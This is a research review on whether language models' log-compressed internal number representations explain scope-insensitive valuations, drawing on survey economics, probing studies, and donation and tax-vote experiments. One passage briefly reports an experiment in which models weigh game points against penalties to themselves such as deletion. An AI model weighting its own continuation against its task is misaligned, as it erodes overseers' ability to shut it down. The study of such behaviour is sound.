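# Log-compressed number representations in language models and insensitivity to large quantities

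## Scope insensitivity and how language models read numbers

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value an outcome nearly the same whether it involves a few lives, animals or acres or a great many. In the textbook case, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*) told people that migrating waterfowl were dying in open waste-oil ponds in the United States and asked what they would pay for rules requiring covers on the ponds. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

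The team used contingent valuation, which means asking people in a survey to price something that isn't sold on any market. They recruited 1,205 people for the bird questionnaire at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta and kept about 850 answers after dropping protests, non-numeric replies and extreme sums. Exxon paid for the work after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it expected damage claims based on such surveys. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

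Defenders of contingent valuation reply that scope insensitivity is avoidable. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts and their answers varied with the amount. Newer surveys have found the same. For example, Chung (2025), in *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, reports higher offers for a programme protecting 50% of the Amazon rainforest than for one protecting 20%.

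The record is more mixed than that reply suggests. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, counted 54% of 111 studies as failing. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, disputes the count, citing a study that Burrows and colleagues mark as a failure although its abstract reports a pass. BP funded the book in which the count appeared, and Whitehead had worked for the State of Florida in its case against BP.

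Part of the dispute is about how many quantities each person sees. In the bird survey each respondent saw one, which is called single evaluation. In joint evaluation, one person sees several quantities together, or one prompt contains them, and Carson notes that people then almost always offer more money for larger quantities. The bird questionnaire also described its three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. This matters for any theory about numbers, because a respondent who went by the percentages saw a small amount in any version.

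Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give answers that are similarly insensitive to size when a prompt asks what different outcomes are worth. Researchers who study the inside of these models have also found that they represent number size on a compressed scale, with the large numbers crowded together. This compression might explain the insensitive answers, but the explanation depends on several steps between the digits in the prompt and the amount in the answer, and it could fail at any of them.

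### Four shapes of valuation

Scope sensitivity is how much a valuation changes when the quantity at stake changes. Scope insensitivity is its absence or weakness. That leaves room for quite different curves, which invented offers for saving birds make plain:

| Shape | 100 birds | 1,000 birds | 10,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Logarithmic | $10 | $15 | $20 |
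| Level | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Falling | $10 | $8 | $6 |

In the proportional row, multiplying the number of birds by ten also multiplies the dollar amount by ten. In the logarithmic row, each tenfold increase in birds adds another $5. "Flat valuation" covers the logarithmic row and every row below it, where value rises much less than in proportion to quantity or does not rise at all.

Most of this can be summarised by the magnitude exponent r in the formula V = k × N^r, where V is the value, N is the quantity and k is a constant. The value is proportional to the quantity when r is 1, stays constant when r is 0, and falls as the quantity grows when r is negative. In the bird survey, going from 2,000 to 200,000 birds multiplies the quantity by 100 and the average offer by 1.1, so r is about 0.02. The logarithmic row has no single exponent because its r is about 0.18 over the first tenfold step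 and 0.12 over the next, and it keeps shrinking as the quantities grow.

Economists use nearly the same measure, called scope elasticity. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) define it as the percentage change in willingness to pay that goes with a percentage change in the size of the good. Of the 21 studies that Burrows and colleagues could analyse this way, twelve had elasticities below 0.2 and only three had elasticities above 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.2, people would pay only about 1.6 times as much for ten times the quantity. Whitehead objects that there is no objective reason to treat 0.2 or 0.5 as the threshold for an adequate response, but also expects elasticities to lie between zero and one. The two sides therefore disagree about whether values rise enough with quantity, but hardly anyone in the debate expects them to rise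 in proportion.

Valuations need not rise in proportion to quantity. The ten-thousandth hectare of panda habitat may be worth less than the first, and Lopes and Kipperberg cite a survey in which willingness to pay started at $0.72 per hectare and had dropped to about zero by 200 hectares. In their own survey on oil spills in Arctic Norway, people showed weak sensitivity to scope, offering 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one.

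Falling valuations are rarer. Carson describes a survey in which people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they did not believe the complete plan would happen. In a second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, people offered less for a programme covering all oil spills than for one covering only small spills. Carson attributes this to the questionnaire, which gave the larger programme a lower chance of success. Falling valuations differ from the other patterns because compression alone cannot produce them. However severe it is, it preserves the order of quantities, so it cannot make a larger quantity seem worth less than a smaller one.

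Lopes and Kipperberg collect 13 explanations for scope insensitivity from the environmental literature, including diminishing returns, badly described goods, small samples and the "warm glow" of giving. None of them is that people perceive large numbers on a compressed scale, an idea that comes from a different field. The closest of the 13 is metric bias, a type of bad description in which respondents value the good on a coarser scale than the researcher intended.

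### Weber's law and the mental number line

That field is psychophysics, the study of how the size of a stimulus relates to its perceived size. Weber's law, from 1834, states that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is a fixed share of their size, called the Weber fraction. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the tools of psychophysics to language models and gives 0.20 as an example of a Weber fraction. Someone with that fraction can just tell 10 dots from 12, a difference of 2 dots. The same person needs a difference of 20 dots when starting from 100, and 200 when starting from 1,000.

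A logarithmic scale has this property because it puts equal ratios at equal distances. On a base-10 scale, 10 is at position 1, 100 at position 2 and 1,000 at position 3. The three bird numbers are at about 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, evenly spaced even though the first gap is 18,000 birds and the second is 180,000. Adding 2,000 birds moves the position by 0.3 when the starting number is 2,000, but by only 0.004 when it is 200,000.

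A compressed scale is any scale on which equal differences lie closer together as the numbers grow. Logarithmic scales are one kind. Square-root scales are another, but they compress numbers less. A square-root scale puts 100 at 10 and 10,000 at 100, while a base-10 logarithmic scale puts them at 2 and 4.

Psychologists call the idea that people represent numbers as positions on an inner line, with small numbers spread out and large ones bunched together, the "mental number line." Written digits show this behavior too, not just dots or tones. According to Cacioli, Moyer and Landauer showed in 1967 that people judge which of two digits is larger more quickly when the digits are further apart. Comparing 2 with 9 takes less time than comparing 8 with 9, even though anyone who can read knows both answers. One explanation for this layout is efficient coding. Small numbers appear far more often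 than large ones, so a system with limited capacity does well to devote more of it to them. Small numbers are also far more common in text, which is a reason to look for the same layout in a system trained on text.

Weber's law alone does not explain the bird survey, because a person who needs a 20% difference to tell two quantities apart can easily tell 2,000 from 200,000. The explanation has to be that value follows position on the line. If a valuation did exactly that, starting at $0 for one bird and reaching $80 for 2,000, it would give about $104 for 20,000 and $128 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds would raise the valuation by only 60%, and the valuations given by people in the Atlanta malls varied even less.

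### From digits to an answer

A language model receives numbers only as text. It first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes, which may be words, pieces of words or groups of digits. A number may be one token or several. Of the two small open models that Cacioli mainly studied, Llama-3-8B reads 700 as one token and Mistral-7B reads it digit by digit. This difference affects how each model works out the number's size.

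Each token then becomes a vector, which in both of these models is a list of 4,096 numbers called activations. The vector passes through 32 layers, and each layer revises it, partly by using information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Information flows only forwards through the text, so at the "7" of 700 Mistral cannot distinguish 7 from 70 or 700. The full number can first be present at the last digit, which is where Cacioli takes the hidden state for numbers of several tokens.

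After its last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. It produces an offer of $80 as a dollar sign followed by one or more digit tokens, and expresses a choice between options A and B as a higher probability on one letter. The readout is whatever later computation turns an internal code for size into that sum or letter.

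A model can give scope-insensitive answers without first working out a value. People who write down donations tend to write $50 or $100, and a model trained on their text could produce such a sum almost regardless of how many birds the prompt mentions.

### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple model (usually linear) that estimates some quantity from the vector. They run the language model on sentences that contain known numbers, save the hidden states, and fit one weight per entry so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to, say, the logarithm of the number. The fitted weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If moving along this direction corresponds to larger numbers, it is a magnitude direction.

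A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Cacioli's probe fitted perfectly at every layer, but with only 26 numbers and vectors of 4,096 entries, it had so many adjustable weights that a perfect fit was to be expected. Testing a probe on numbers it was not trained on removes this problem, but the probe may still be tracking something that correlates with size. The number of digits is an obvious candidate, since it goes up by one with each factor of ten, just as the base-10 logarithm does.

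Even if the probe passes those checks too, it shows only that the size of the number can be recovered from the hidden state with the right weights. Hidden states contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the next token, so later layers may not use the direction the probe found. They may instead get the size from elsewhere in the vector or from the digits, or not use it at all.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a representation, by changing hidden states during a run and checking whether the output changes. Cacioli took 200 prompts about which of two quantities was larger, pushed the hidden state along the magnitude direction by four different amounts without changing anything at right angles to it, and measured how much the probability of the answer shifted. As a control, Cacioli repeated the pushes along ten random directions, because any change to a hidden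 state may disrupt the output. If only pushes along the magnitude direction shift the answer's probability, the model is probably using that direction for the task.

Evidence that a model uses a direction for one task may not apply to another. The model may use the direction to judge which of two numbers is larger, but not to choose an amount to offer for saving birds. A null result is also weak evidence, since the model may represent size in a form that a linear intervention does not change. Patching results are also hard to interpret when valuations are flat. If changing 2,000 to 200,000 in the prompt barely changes the offer, changing the hidden state to match should barely change it either, whether or not the model uses the magnitude direction.

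### The hypothesis

The proposal that compressed numbers cause flat valuations is really three claims, and it needs all of them.

1. The model stores size compressed. Somewhere in its layers 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 lie at positions spaced more by their ratios than by their differences.

2. Valuation reads that store. When the model names a sum or picks an option, the readout takes the quantity from those positions, and not from the digits, the surrounding words or a habit of writing round figures.

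3. The reading does not undo the compression. This is the easiest claim to overlook. A slide rule stores numbers on a logarithmic scale and still gives correct products, because the markings convert each position back into the number it stands for. A model could do the equivalent, and then a compressed store would leave its valuations as steep as any others. For the hypothesis to work, the squeezed spacing has to survive all the way into the answer.

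## How model valuations change with the quantity at stake

Researchers have tested how language models respond to quantity mainly by asking them to choose between two outcomes, make a donation, or judge whether a policy is worth its price. Choices between outcomes produce a roughly logarithmic curve, while donations tend to fall as the number of victims grows, and willingness to pay for a policy barely changes.

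### Choices between outcomes

The logarithmic curve comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they preferred. Outcomes included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the model could answer only A or B. In most experiments the team asked each question ten times in each order, because some models default to one letter when they have no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. When the order is swapped, a model that keeps picking the same letter ends up choosing each outcome half the time, which the team counted as indifference.

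From the shares of A and B answers, the team worked backwards to a utility for each outcome. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the size of the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Utility in this sense measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. Its zero point is arbitrary, so it has no magnitude exponent of the kind that dollar amounts have.

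To study quantity, the team used outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in one country or years of healthy life for one person. For each good they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, b is the utility of a single unit and a is the slope, which sets how much utility rises each time the quantity grows by a given factor.

Mazeika and colleagues describe the fit as often very good, and very close for GPT-4o's choices about the wellbeing of different people. They dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, so the published exchange rates come only from goods whose curves fit well. This cut-off is fairly strict, since it allows a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale where utilities run from roughly −3 to 3.

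However, other curves can fit the data about as closely as a logarithm. The power curve N^0.05, for example, rises by 0.12 from 1 to 10, by 0.14 from 10 to 100 and by 0.15 from 100 to 1,000. These steps are hard to distinguish from the equal steps of a logarithmic curve when the data are noisy. The safer conclusion is that utility rises with quantity and depends far more on the ratios between quantities than on the differences.

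### The arithmetic of logarithmic utility

Suppose that the slope a is 0.5 for lives saved and that the square root in the choice formula equals 1. Going from 1 life to 10 raises utility by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, and the model prefers the larger number 87.5% of the time. Going from 100,000 lives to 1,000,000 raises utility by the same amount, so the model prefers the larger number equally often, even though the difference is now 900,000 lives instead of 9. If the choice is between 100,000 lives and 100,010, the gap in utility is only 0.00005, and the model prefers the larger number close to 50% of the time.

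The same curves give exchange rates between goods. An amount of X is worth as much as an amount of Y when their utilities are equal, which happens at

N_Y = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a_Y) × N_X^(a_X / a_Y)

If both goods have the same slope, the second exponent is 1 and the rate is the same at every scale. For example, if both slopes are 0.5 and b is 1.15 higher for X, one unit of X is worth ten of Y, and a million units of X are worth ten million of Y.

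If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the quantity. Suppose that X has a slope of 0.5, Y has a slope of 0.25 and both have the same b:

| Units of X | Equally valued units of Y | Units of Y per unit of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The model would seem to value X and Y equally in questions about single units, but to value X a thousand times as much as Y in questions about thousands of units.

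This affects how to read the best-known results of *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.), which reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Each ratio holds at every scale only if the two curves have the same slope. If the slopes differ, the ratio describes the model's choices around one quantity and may be quite wrong at another.

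In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated this method on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, with up to 1,000 people or animals saved. They checked whether saving more members of the same religion, nationality or species always had a higher utility. The rank correlation between number and utility averaged 0.9998, where 1 means perfect order. Quantity therefore does affect these models' choices between outcomes, and none of the utility curves are flat or falling.

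A rank correlation measures the order of the utilities but not the shape of the curve, and some utilities rise more slowly than a logarithm. For Qwen3.6 Plus, the utility of saving cockroaches was −2.49 for one, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for sixty. Going from one to two added 0.36, while going from two to sixty added only 0.19. On a logarithmic curve, the second step would have added almost five times as much as the first.

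The cockroaches also show that a nearly flat curve can imply an extreme exchange rate. The same model assigned a utility of 2.15 to saving one human. A logarithmic curve through its values for one and sixty cockroaches reaches 2.15 at about 10^15 cockroaches. Nobody asked the model about a number that large, and the figure mostly reflects how far a shallow curve has to be extended. Quantity can still outweigh species in these rankings. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving sixty giraffes above saving one human.

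There are no comparable curves for more recent models yet. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries using pairwise choices made by models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it doesn't attach quantities to the items it ranks.

### Donations to one victim and to millions

Models can offer to donate less money when there are more victims. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave 16 models a hypothetical $5 and asked how many whole dollars they would donate. The study is about the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group known only through statistics. One of its ten experiments varied the number of victims from 1 to 3,000,000 in six steps, with about 2,500 answers.

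The average donation fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million, or about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of victims. This gives a magnitude exponent of about −0.02, which is similar in size but opposite in sign to the exponent of about 0.02 in the bird survey by Desvousges and colleagues.

Raiyan interprets the drop as psychophysical numbing, in which each additional life matters less as the number of lives grows, and points out that a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line. But numbing would make the total valuation rise by smaller and smaller amounts. A compressed number scale could produce that pattern, but it could not make the total fall, as it did in this experiment. The curves also bend in opposite directions, because a falling logarithmic curve drops steeply and then levels out, while numbing produces a curve that climbs steeply and then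 levels out.

Neither curve fits well. The logarithmic curve accounts for 6% of the variation in donations (R² = .060) and the straight line for 2% (.020). Most of the variation comes from differences between models and from how the appeal describes the victims.

The models differ so much that the average describes few of them. For Llama 3 70B, the number of victims accounts for 33% of the variation, and Raiyan describes its decline as steep. For IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, it accounts for none. Granite may have been too close to the maximum for its donations to vary much, because in another experiment it gave $5.00 to a named child and $4.90 to anonymous millions. The maximum does not explain the result for Qwen3-235B, which gave $4.29 and $3.40 in that same experiment.

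A separate experiment compared one victim with a group of eight. When the appeal contained no personal details, the models gave $3.33 to one victim and $3.13 to eight. When it included names, ages, places and life stories, they gave $3.598 to one and $3.594 to eight, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Compression does not easily explain this near-equality, because one and eight are almost as far apart on a logarithmic scale as one and ten, so a valuation that followed the scale should have risen.

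Raiyan also compared a single named child with millions of people described only by statistics. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the millions, but several gave more to the millions. GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the child and $3.95 to the millions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave $2.80 and $3.10. This is a poor test of scope sensitivity because the descriptions differ as well as the numbers, but it suggests that not all language models give less when more people need help.

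### Votes on cleaner water

Economists have long tested survey valuations that can't be checked against a true value by asking whether people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this test to six models, using a published survey on water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. They told each model that it was advising a four-person household with a given income, described a clean-up policy funded by an annual tax lasting five years, and asked for a yes or no vote. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000. They defined the model's willingness to pay as the first tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes.

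Their scope tests changed either how much the water improved or where it improved:

- **Nested improvement.** One policy raised all water below the second-best of six quality levels up to that level, and another raised it only to the third-best. The first policy does everything the second does and more, so it should be worth at least as much.
- **Distance.** A policy for a watershed far from the household should be worth less than the same policy for the household's own watershed.
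- **Spatial extent.** A policy for the whole study region, which contains the household's watershed and is about 25 times larger, should be worth at least as much as the local policy.

Every model passed the first two tests wherever the researchers could score them, except Claude Haiku 4.5, which had one violation on the nested test that was within the noise. Newer models did better than older ones on the third test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local watershed in five of eight. In the clearest failure, Sonnet 4.5 valued the local policy at $1,620 a year and the regional one at $919 for a household earning $35,000.

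The other two models hardly responded to price. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. For most policies it is impossible to tell how much these models valued the water, so their passes on the scope tests mean little.

Passing is also a low bar for the newer models, because the test requires only that value does not fall. Alexander and Kling's estimates for a one-level improvement in water quality and a household income of $75,000 show how little it rises:

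| | Local watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People in the original survey | $316 | $165 | $300 |

For both models, an area about 25 times larger is worth about 1.3 times as much. Across all three kinds of improvement, the ratio ranges from 0.9 to 1.5, which gives magnitude exponents between about −0.04 and 0.12. The ratios below 1 are from Sonnet 5. It still passed the test because the researchers scored the votes themselves, and the reversal in the fitted estimates was within the noise.

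Some of this flatness is reasonable, because most of the region is far from the household and people care more about water near home. But distance doesn't explain all of it. Sonnet 5 would pay $462 to improve one distant watershed, but it would pay only $308 more to improve the whole region than to improve the local watershed, even though the region adds an area equal to about 24 more watersheds. GPT-5.6 Terra shows the same pattern, with $925 for one distant watershed and $443 for all the additional area. A household's limited budget or diminishing returns could explain the gap. The people in the original survey were no more sensitive to area, and on average they valued the region slightly less than their own watershed, though their watersheds varied in size.

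The form of the question also changed the answers. In an earlier round, the researchers asked four of the models to name the highest tax the household should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers were between $575 and $1,650, although in the referendum it voted yes at $3,000 every time, even for a household with a lower income. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Both increases were larger than those the newer models made when the area grew 25-fold.

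Research on private goods has found similar results. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that a longer description of the same harbour view nearly doubled the amount Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for it in a hotel room, and more than quadrupled the amount for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A model's stated value can therefore be highly sensitive to the prompt and still respond weakly to quantity.

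### Whether the utilities affect behaviour

All of these valuations come from asking models about value. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether they also work as incentives. They told each of seven models that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's utility ranking. A panel of three other models then compared the two texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

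The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility did not raise the win rate, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The models could write better when explicitly asked to do their best, and the resulting text won 76.8% of the time. They also processed the information about what the sponsor would fund, since they wrote worse when the outcome was harmful than when there was none.

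This is limited evidence about quantity, because the paired outcomes often differed in who would benefit as well as in how many. The comparison between 1,000 lives and nothing at stake is still informative, because even a heavily compressed scale puts 1,000 far from zero. If the models' effort followed their utilities, it should have differed between those two cases. The models seem not to turn their utilities into effort, and a better representation of large numbers would not fix that.

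Elicited utilities predict some other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice on donations matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The utilities therefore seem to predict answers to questions that resemble the original choices much better than they predict how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, which may differ.

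Other experiments with direct trade-offs have also found flat responses. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) had models play a game in which the highest-scoring move carried a penalty for the model, such as deletion or less computing power, rated from 0 to 10. It found no detectable trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. These quantities are ratings rather than lives, but log compression keeps small numbers the furthest apart, so it does not explain the flat responses.

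In *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models steered tractors and could use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. In about 22% of cases, the route around an animal was no longer than the route over it, and some models still ran the animal over. The transcripts generally showed indifference rather than cruelty. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If a model gives an animal no weight, adding more animals will not change its choice, however accurately it represents their number.

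### Which shapes occur

No method has produced valuations that rise in proportion to quantity. The main results are:

| Method | Models | Shape as quantity grows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two outcomes | GPT-4o (Mazeika and colleagues) | Rising, close to logarithmic |
| Choosing between two outcomes | Seven models including DeepSeek V3.2 (Zhou and Ackerman) | Rising, in some cases more slowly than a logarithm |
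| Donating part of $5 | Average of 16 models, and more steeply Llama 3 70B (Raiyan) | Falling |
| Donating part of $5 | Qwen3-235B and Granite 3.3 8B (Raiyan) | Level |
| Voting on a tax | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra (Alexander and Kling) | Nearly level, mostly rising slightly |
| Voting on a tax | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o (Alexander and Kling) | Often falling when the area grows |

Models' ratings of how good or bad a sum of money would feel also depend only weakly on the size of the sum. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports exponents between 0.01 and 0.37 when models saw one sum at a time.

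The same model's valuations can change with quantity in different ways from one task to another. GPT-4o's utilities rise with the logarithm of quantity when it chooses between outcomes, but its willingness to pay for clean water often falls as the area of water grows. In the choices Zhou and Ackerman gave it, Kimi K2.5 consistently preferred saving more people to saving fewer of the same religion or nationality. In Raiyan's study, it gave $4.36 to one named child and $3.18 to millions of people, but the child also had a story, so the number of people was not the only difference.

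A compressed number scale could therefore explain only some of the results. It fits the rising curves from forced choices best, and it might contribute to the nearly constant values that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra put on cleaner water. It can't by itself explain the falling donations, the equal sums for one victim and eight, or the lack of extra effort for 1,000 lives.

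## What a compressed number scale would do to valuations

Suppose a model stores each number N at the position m = ln N. How steeply its valuations rise with N still depends on the readout that turns m into an answer, so the compressed scale alone does not make valuations flat.

### Two readouts of one code

The simplest readout is linear. It multiplies m by one constant and adds another:

V = a × m + b = a ln N + b

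This carries the compression straight into the answer, since every tenfold increase in quantity adds the same amount, 2.3 × a.

A different readout raises e to the power of m:

V = e^m = e^(ln N) = N

A model that represents numbers on a logarithmic scale can still value things in proportion to their quantity, because the logarithm gives each number its own position and loses no information. The scale flattens valuations only if the readout is too limited to undo the logarithm, or if the representation is too noisy to recover the exact number.

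A limited readout is quite possible. A language model's layers can compute nonlinear functions, so a model could learn to approximate the exponential that would undo the log compression, but only if that helped it predict text. Models also fail to use information they hold. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Mistral-7B. The classifier picked the larger of two numbers in different notations 96% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

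When the answer is a sum of money, though, even a linear readout need not flatten it, because the answer is a number too. A model that offers $80 has to produce the digits of 80, and it may arrive at that amount on the same kind of compressed scale. The readout then runs from one logarithmic scale to another:

ln V = r ln N + c, which is the same as V = k × N^r, with k = e^c

This formula defines the magnitude exponent r. If r is 1, the compression of the bird count and the compression of the dollar amount cancel, and the offer is proportional to the number of birds. To get the exponent of about 0.02 in the bird survey, the readout would have to shrink distances on the scale about fiftyfold, and the logarithmic code would not explain that shrinkage.

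The hypothesis is more plausible for forced choices. If each option's score is a linear function of its stored position on the logarithmic scale, the choices will follow a logarithmic utility curve like those Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

Inferring a logarithmic code from a logarithmic-looking curve is risky. Chesney and Matthews (2013) make this point about children who mark the positions of numbers on a line. A child who places familiar numbers correctly but is unsure about larger ones can produce two straight segments, the second shallower than the first, and a logarithmic curve fits them reasonably well. A model whose valuations rose in proportion to the number of birds up to a hundred, and only slightly after that, would produce the same kind of data.

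A linear readout can also match almost any of the exponents measured in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which range from 0.01 to 0.37 and came from separate ratings of 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12. The match depends on b and on the unit in which the model stores the amounts, and the number code determines neither. If a model stores the amounts in pence and b is 0, its rating for £12 is 2.4 times its rating for £0.20, which gives an average exponent of 0.21. If it stores them in pounds, with b still 0, its ratings for amounts below £1 are negative, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Raising b can bring the exponent arbitrarily close to zero.

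### The bird survey on a logarithmic curve

The bird survey shows how much work b can do. A logarithmic curve that starts at $0 for one bird rises much too fast for the actual offers, while one with a free starting point fits far better:

| Birds saved | Average offer | Log curve from $0 for one bird | Log curve with a free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $78 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $104 | $82 |
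| 200,000 | $88 | $128 | $86 |

The better curve starts at $65 for a single bird and adds $4 for each tenfold increase. Most of every offer is therefore money that people would pay regardless of the number of birds, and a theory of how they perceive numbers doesn't explain why they would pay $65 to save one bird. They might want to support the cause, or they might be in the habit of giving round sums.

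If the starting point can take any value, the data do not favour compression either. A straight line that starts at about $79 and adds 5 cents for every thousand birds gives $79, $79 and $88, which is closer to the real averages than the logarithmic curve is. But three averages are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

A logarithmic code cannot produce a plateau on its own. The curve a ln N + b gets shallower as N grows, but it rises without limit. A linear readout matches the constant median offer of $25 only if a is 0, in which case the offer does not depend on N at all. Another factor, such as a rating scale with a maximum or a preference for round figures, can turn a slow rise into a plateau. At $4 per tenfold increase in the number of birds, someone who answers only in multiples of $25 would need more than a millionfold increase to move up one step.

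Falling valuations would require a negative a, which would produce a fall on an uncompressed scale just as easily.

### How noise lowers the exponent

Noise is the more interesting possibility, because it flattens valuations even with the best possible readout. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020) derived this effect in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* to explain why people turn down small bets at good odds.

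Let the stored position be

x = ln N + error

where the error follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The error has the same spread for every N, so mistakes are a constant share of the number, as in Weber's law. The readout also has some expectation about which numbers tend to come up. Let ln N follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s before the model reads the number. The best estimate of ln N is then a compromise between the reading and the expectation:

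estimate of ln N = w × x + (1 − w) × μ, where w = s² / (s² + σ²)

With no noise, w is 1 and the estimate is simply the reading. As the noise grows, w falls and the estimate moves towards the typical number. Converting back from logarithms and averaging over the errors gives

average estimate of N = A × N^w

where A is a constant. If value is proportional to the estimated number, w is the magnitude exponent.

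For example, suppose the noise is as large as the spread of the numbers, so that w is 0.5, and the typical number is 1,000. Apart from a constant factor, a reading of 100,000 leads to an estimate of 10,000, and a reading of 10 leads to an estimate of 100. People make this kind of error when they estimate the number of dots in a picture. According to Khaw and colleagues, they overestimate small collections and underestimate large ones, and a power curve with an exponent below 1 fits their average estimates reasonably well.

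A person can perceive the same number differently each time, but a language model computes essentially the same hidden states each time it runs on the same prompt. "Noise" in a model must therefore be a fixed error that depends on the number and the words around it. The error would vary between paraphrases of a question but not between repetitions of it.

To see how much flattening to expect, take s from the amounts in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.2. For σ, Yuchi and colleagues provide a rough estimate: their probe on Mistral-7B recovered numbers in scientific papers with a median error of 19%. If the errors follow a bell curve, σ is about 0.26, and

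w = 1.2² / (1.2² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.96

At that exponent, £12 would count for about 50 times as much as £0.20 instead of 60 times, which is hardly a distortion at all. The exponents that models actually show would take far more noise:

| Magnitude exponent | σ required | Misreading of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.3 times |
| 0.37 | 1.6 | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 11 times |
| 0.01 | 12 | over 100,000 times |

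A model with an exponent of 0.2 would have to routinely confuse £1 with £11. With an exponent of 0.01, the model would have to misread numbers so badly that it could not hold a conversation about prices.

The choice of s also favors the hypothesis. Each prompt contains only one amount and doesn't show that the experiment stops at £12, so s should presumably reflect the much wider range of sums in the model's training text. If s were 3, an exponent of 0.2 would require a σ of 6, or misreadings by a factor of about 400.

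The figure of 0.96 is uncertain, partly because the probe and the valuations come from different models. Yuchi and colleagues probed only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the ratings come from models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The same probe had an R² of only 0.51 on scientific papers, so some of its errors must have been far larger than 19%. In the noise model above, the R² of the best estimate equals w, which would put the exponent near 0.5 for numbers as varied as those in the papers, and lower for a narrower range of numbers.

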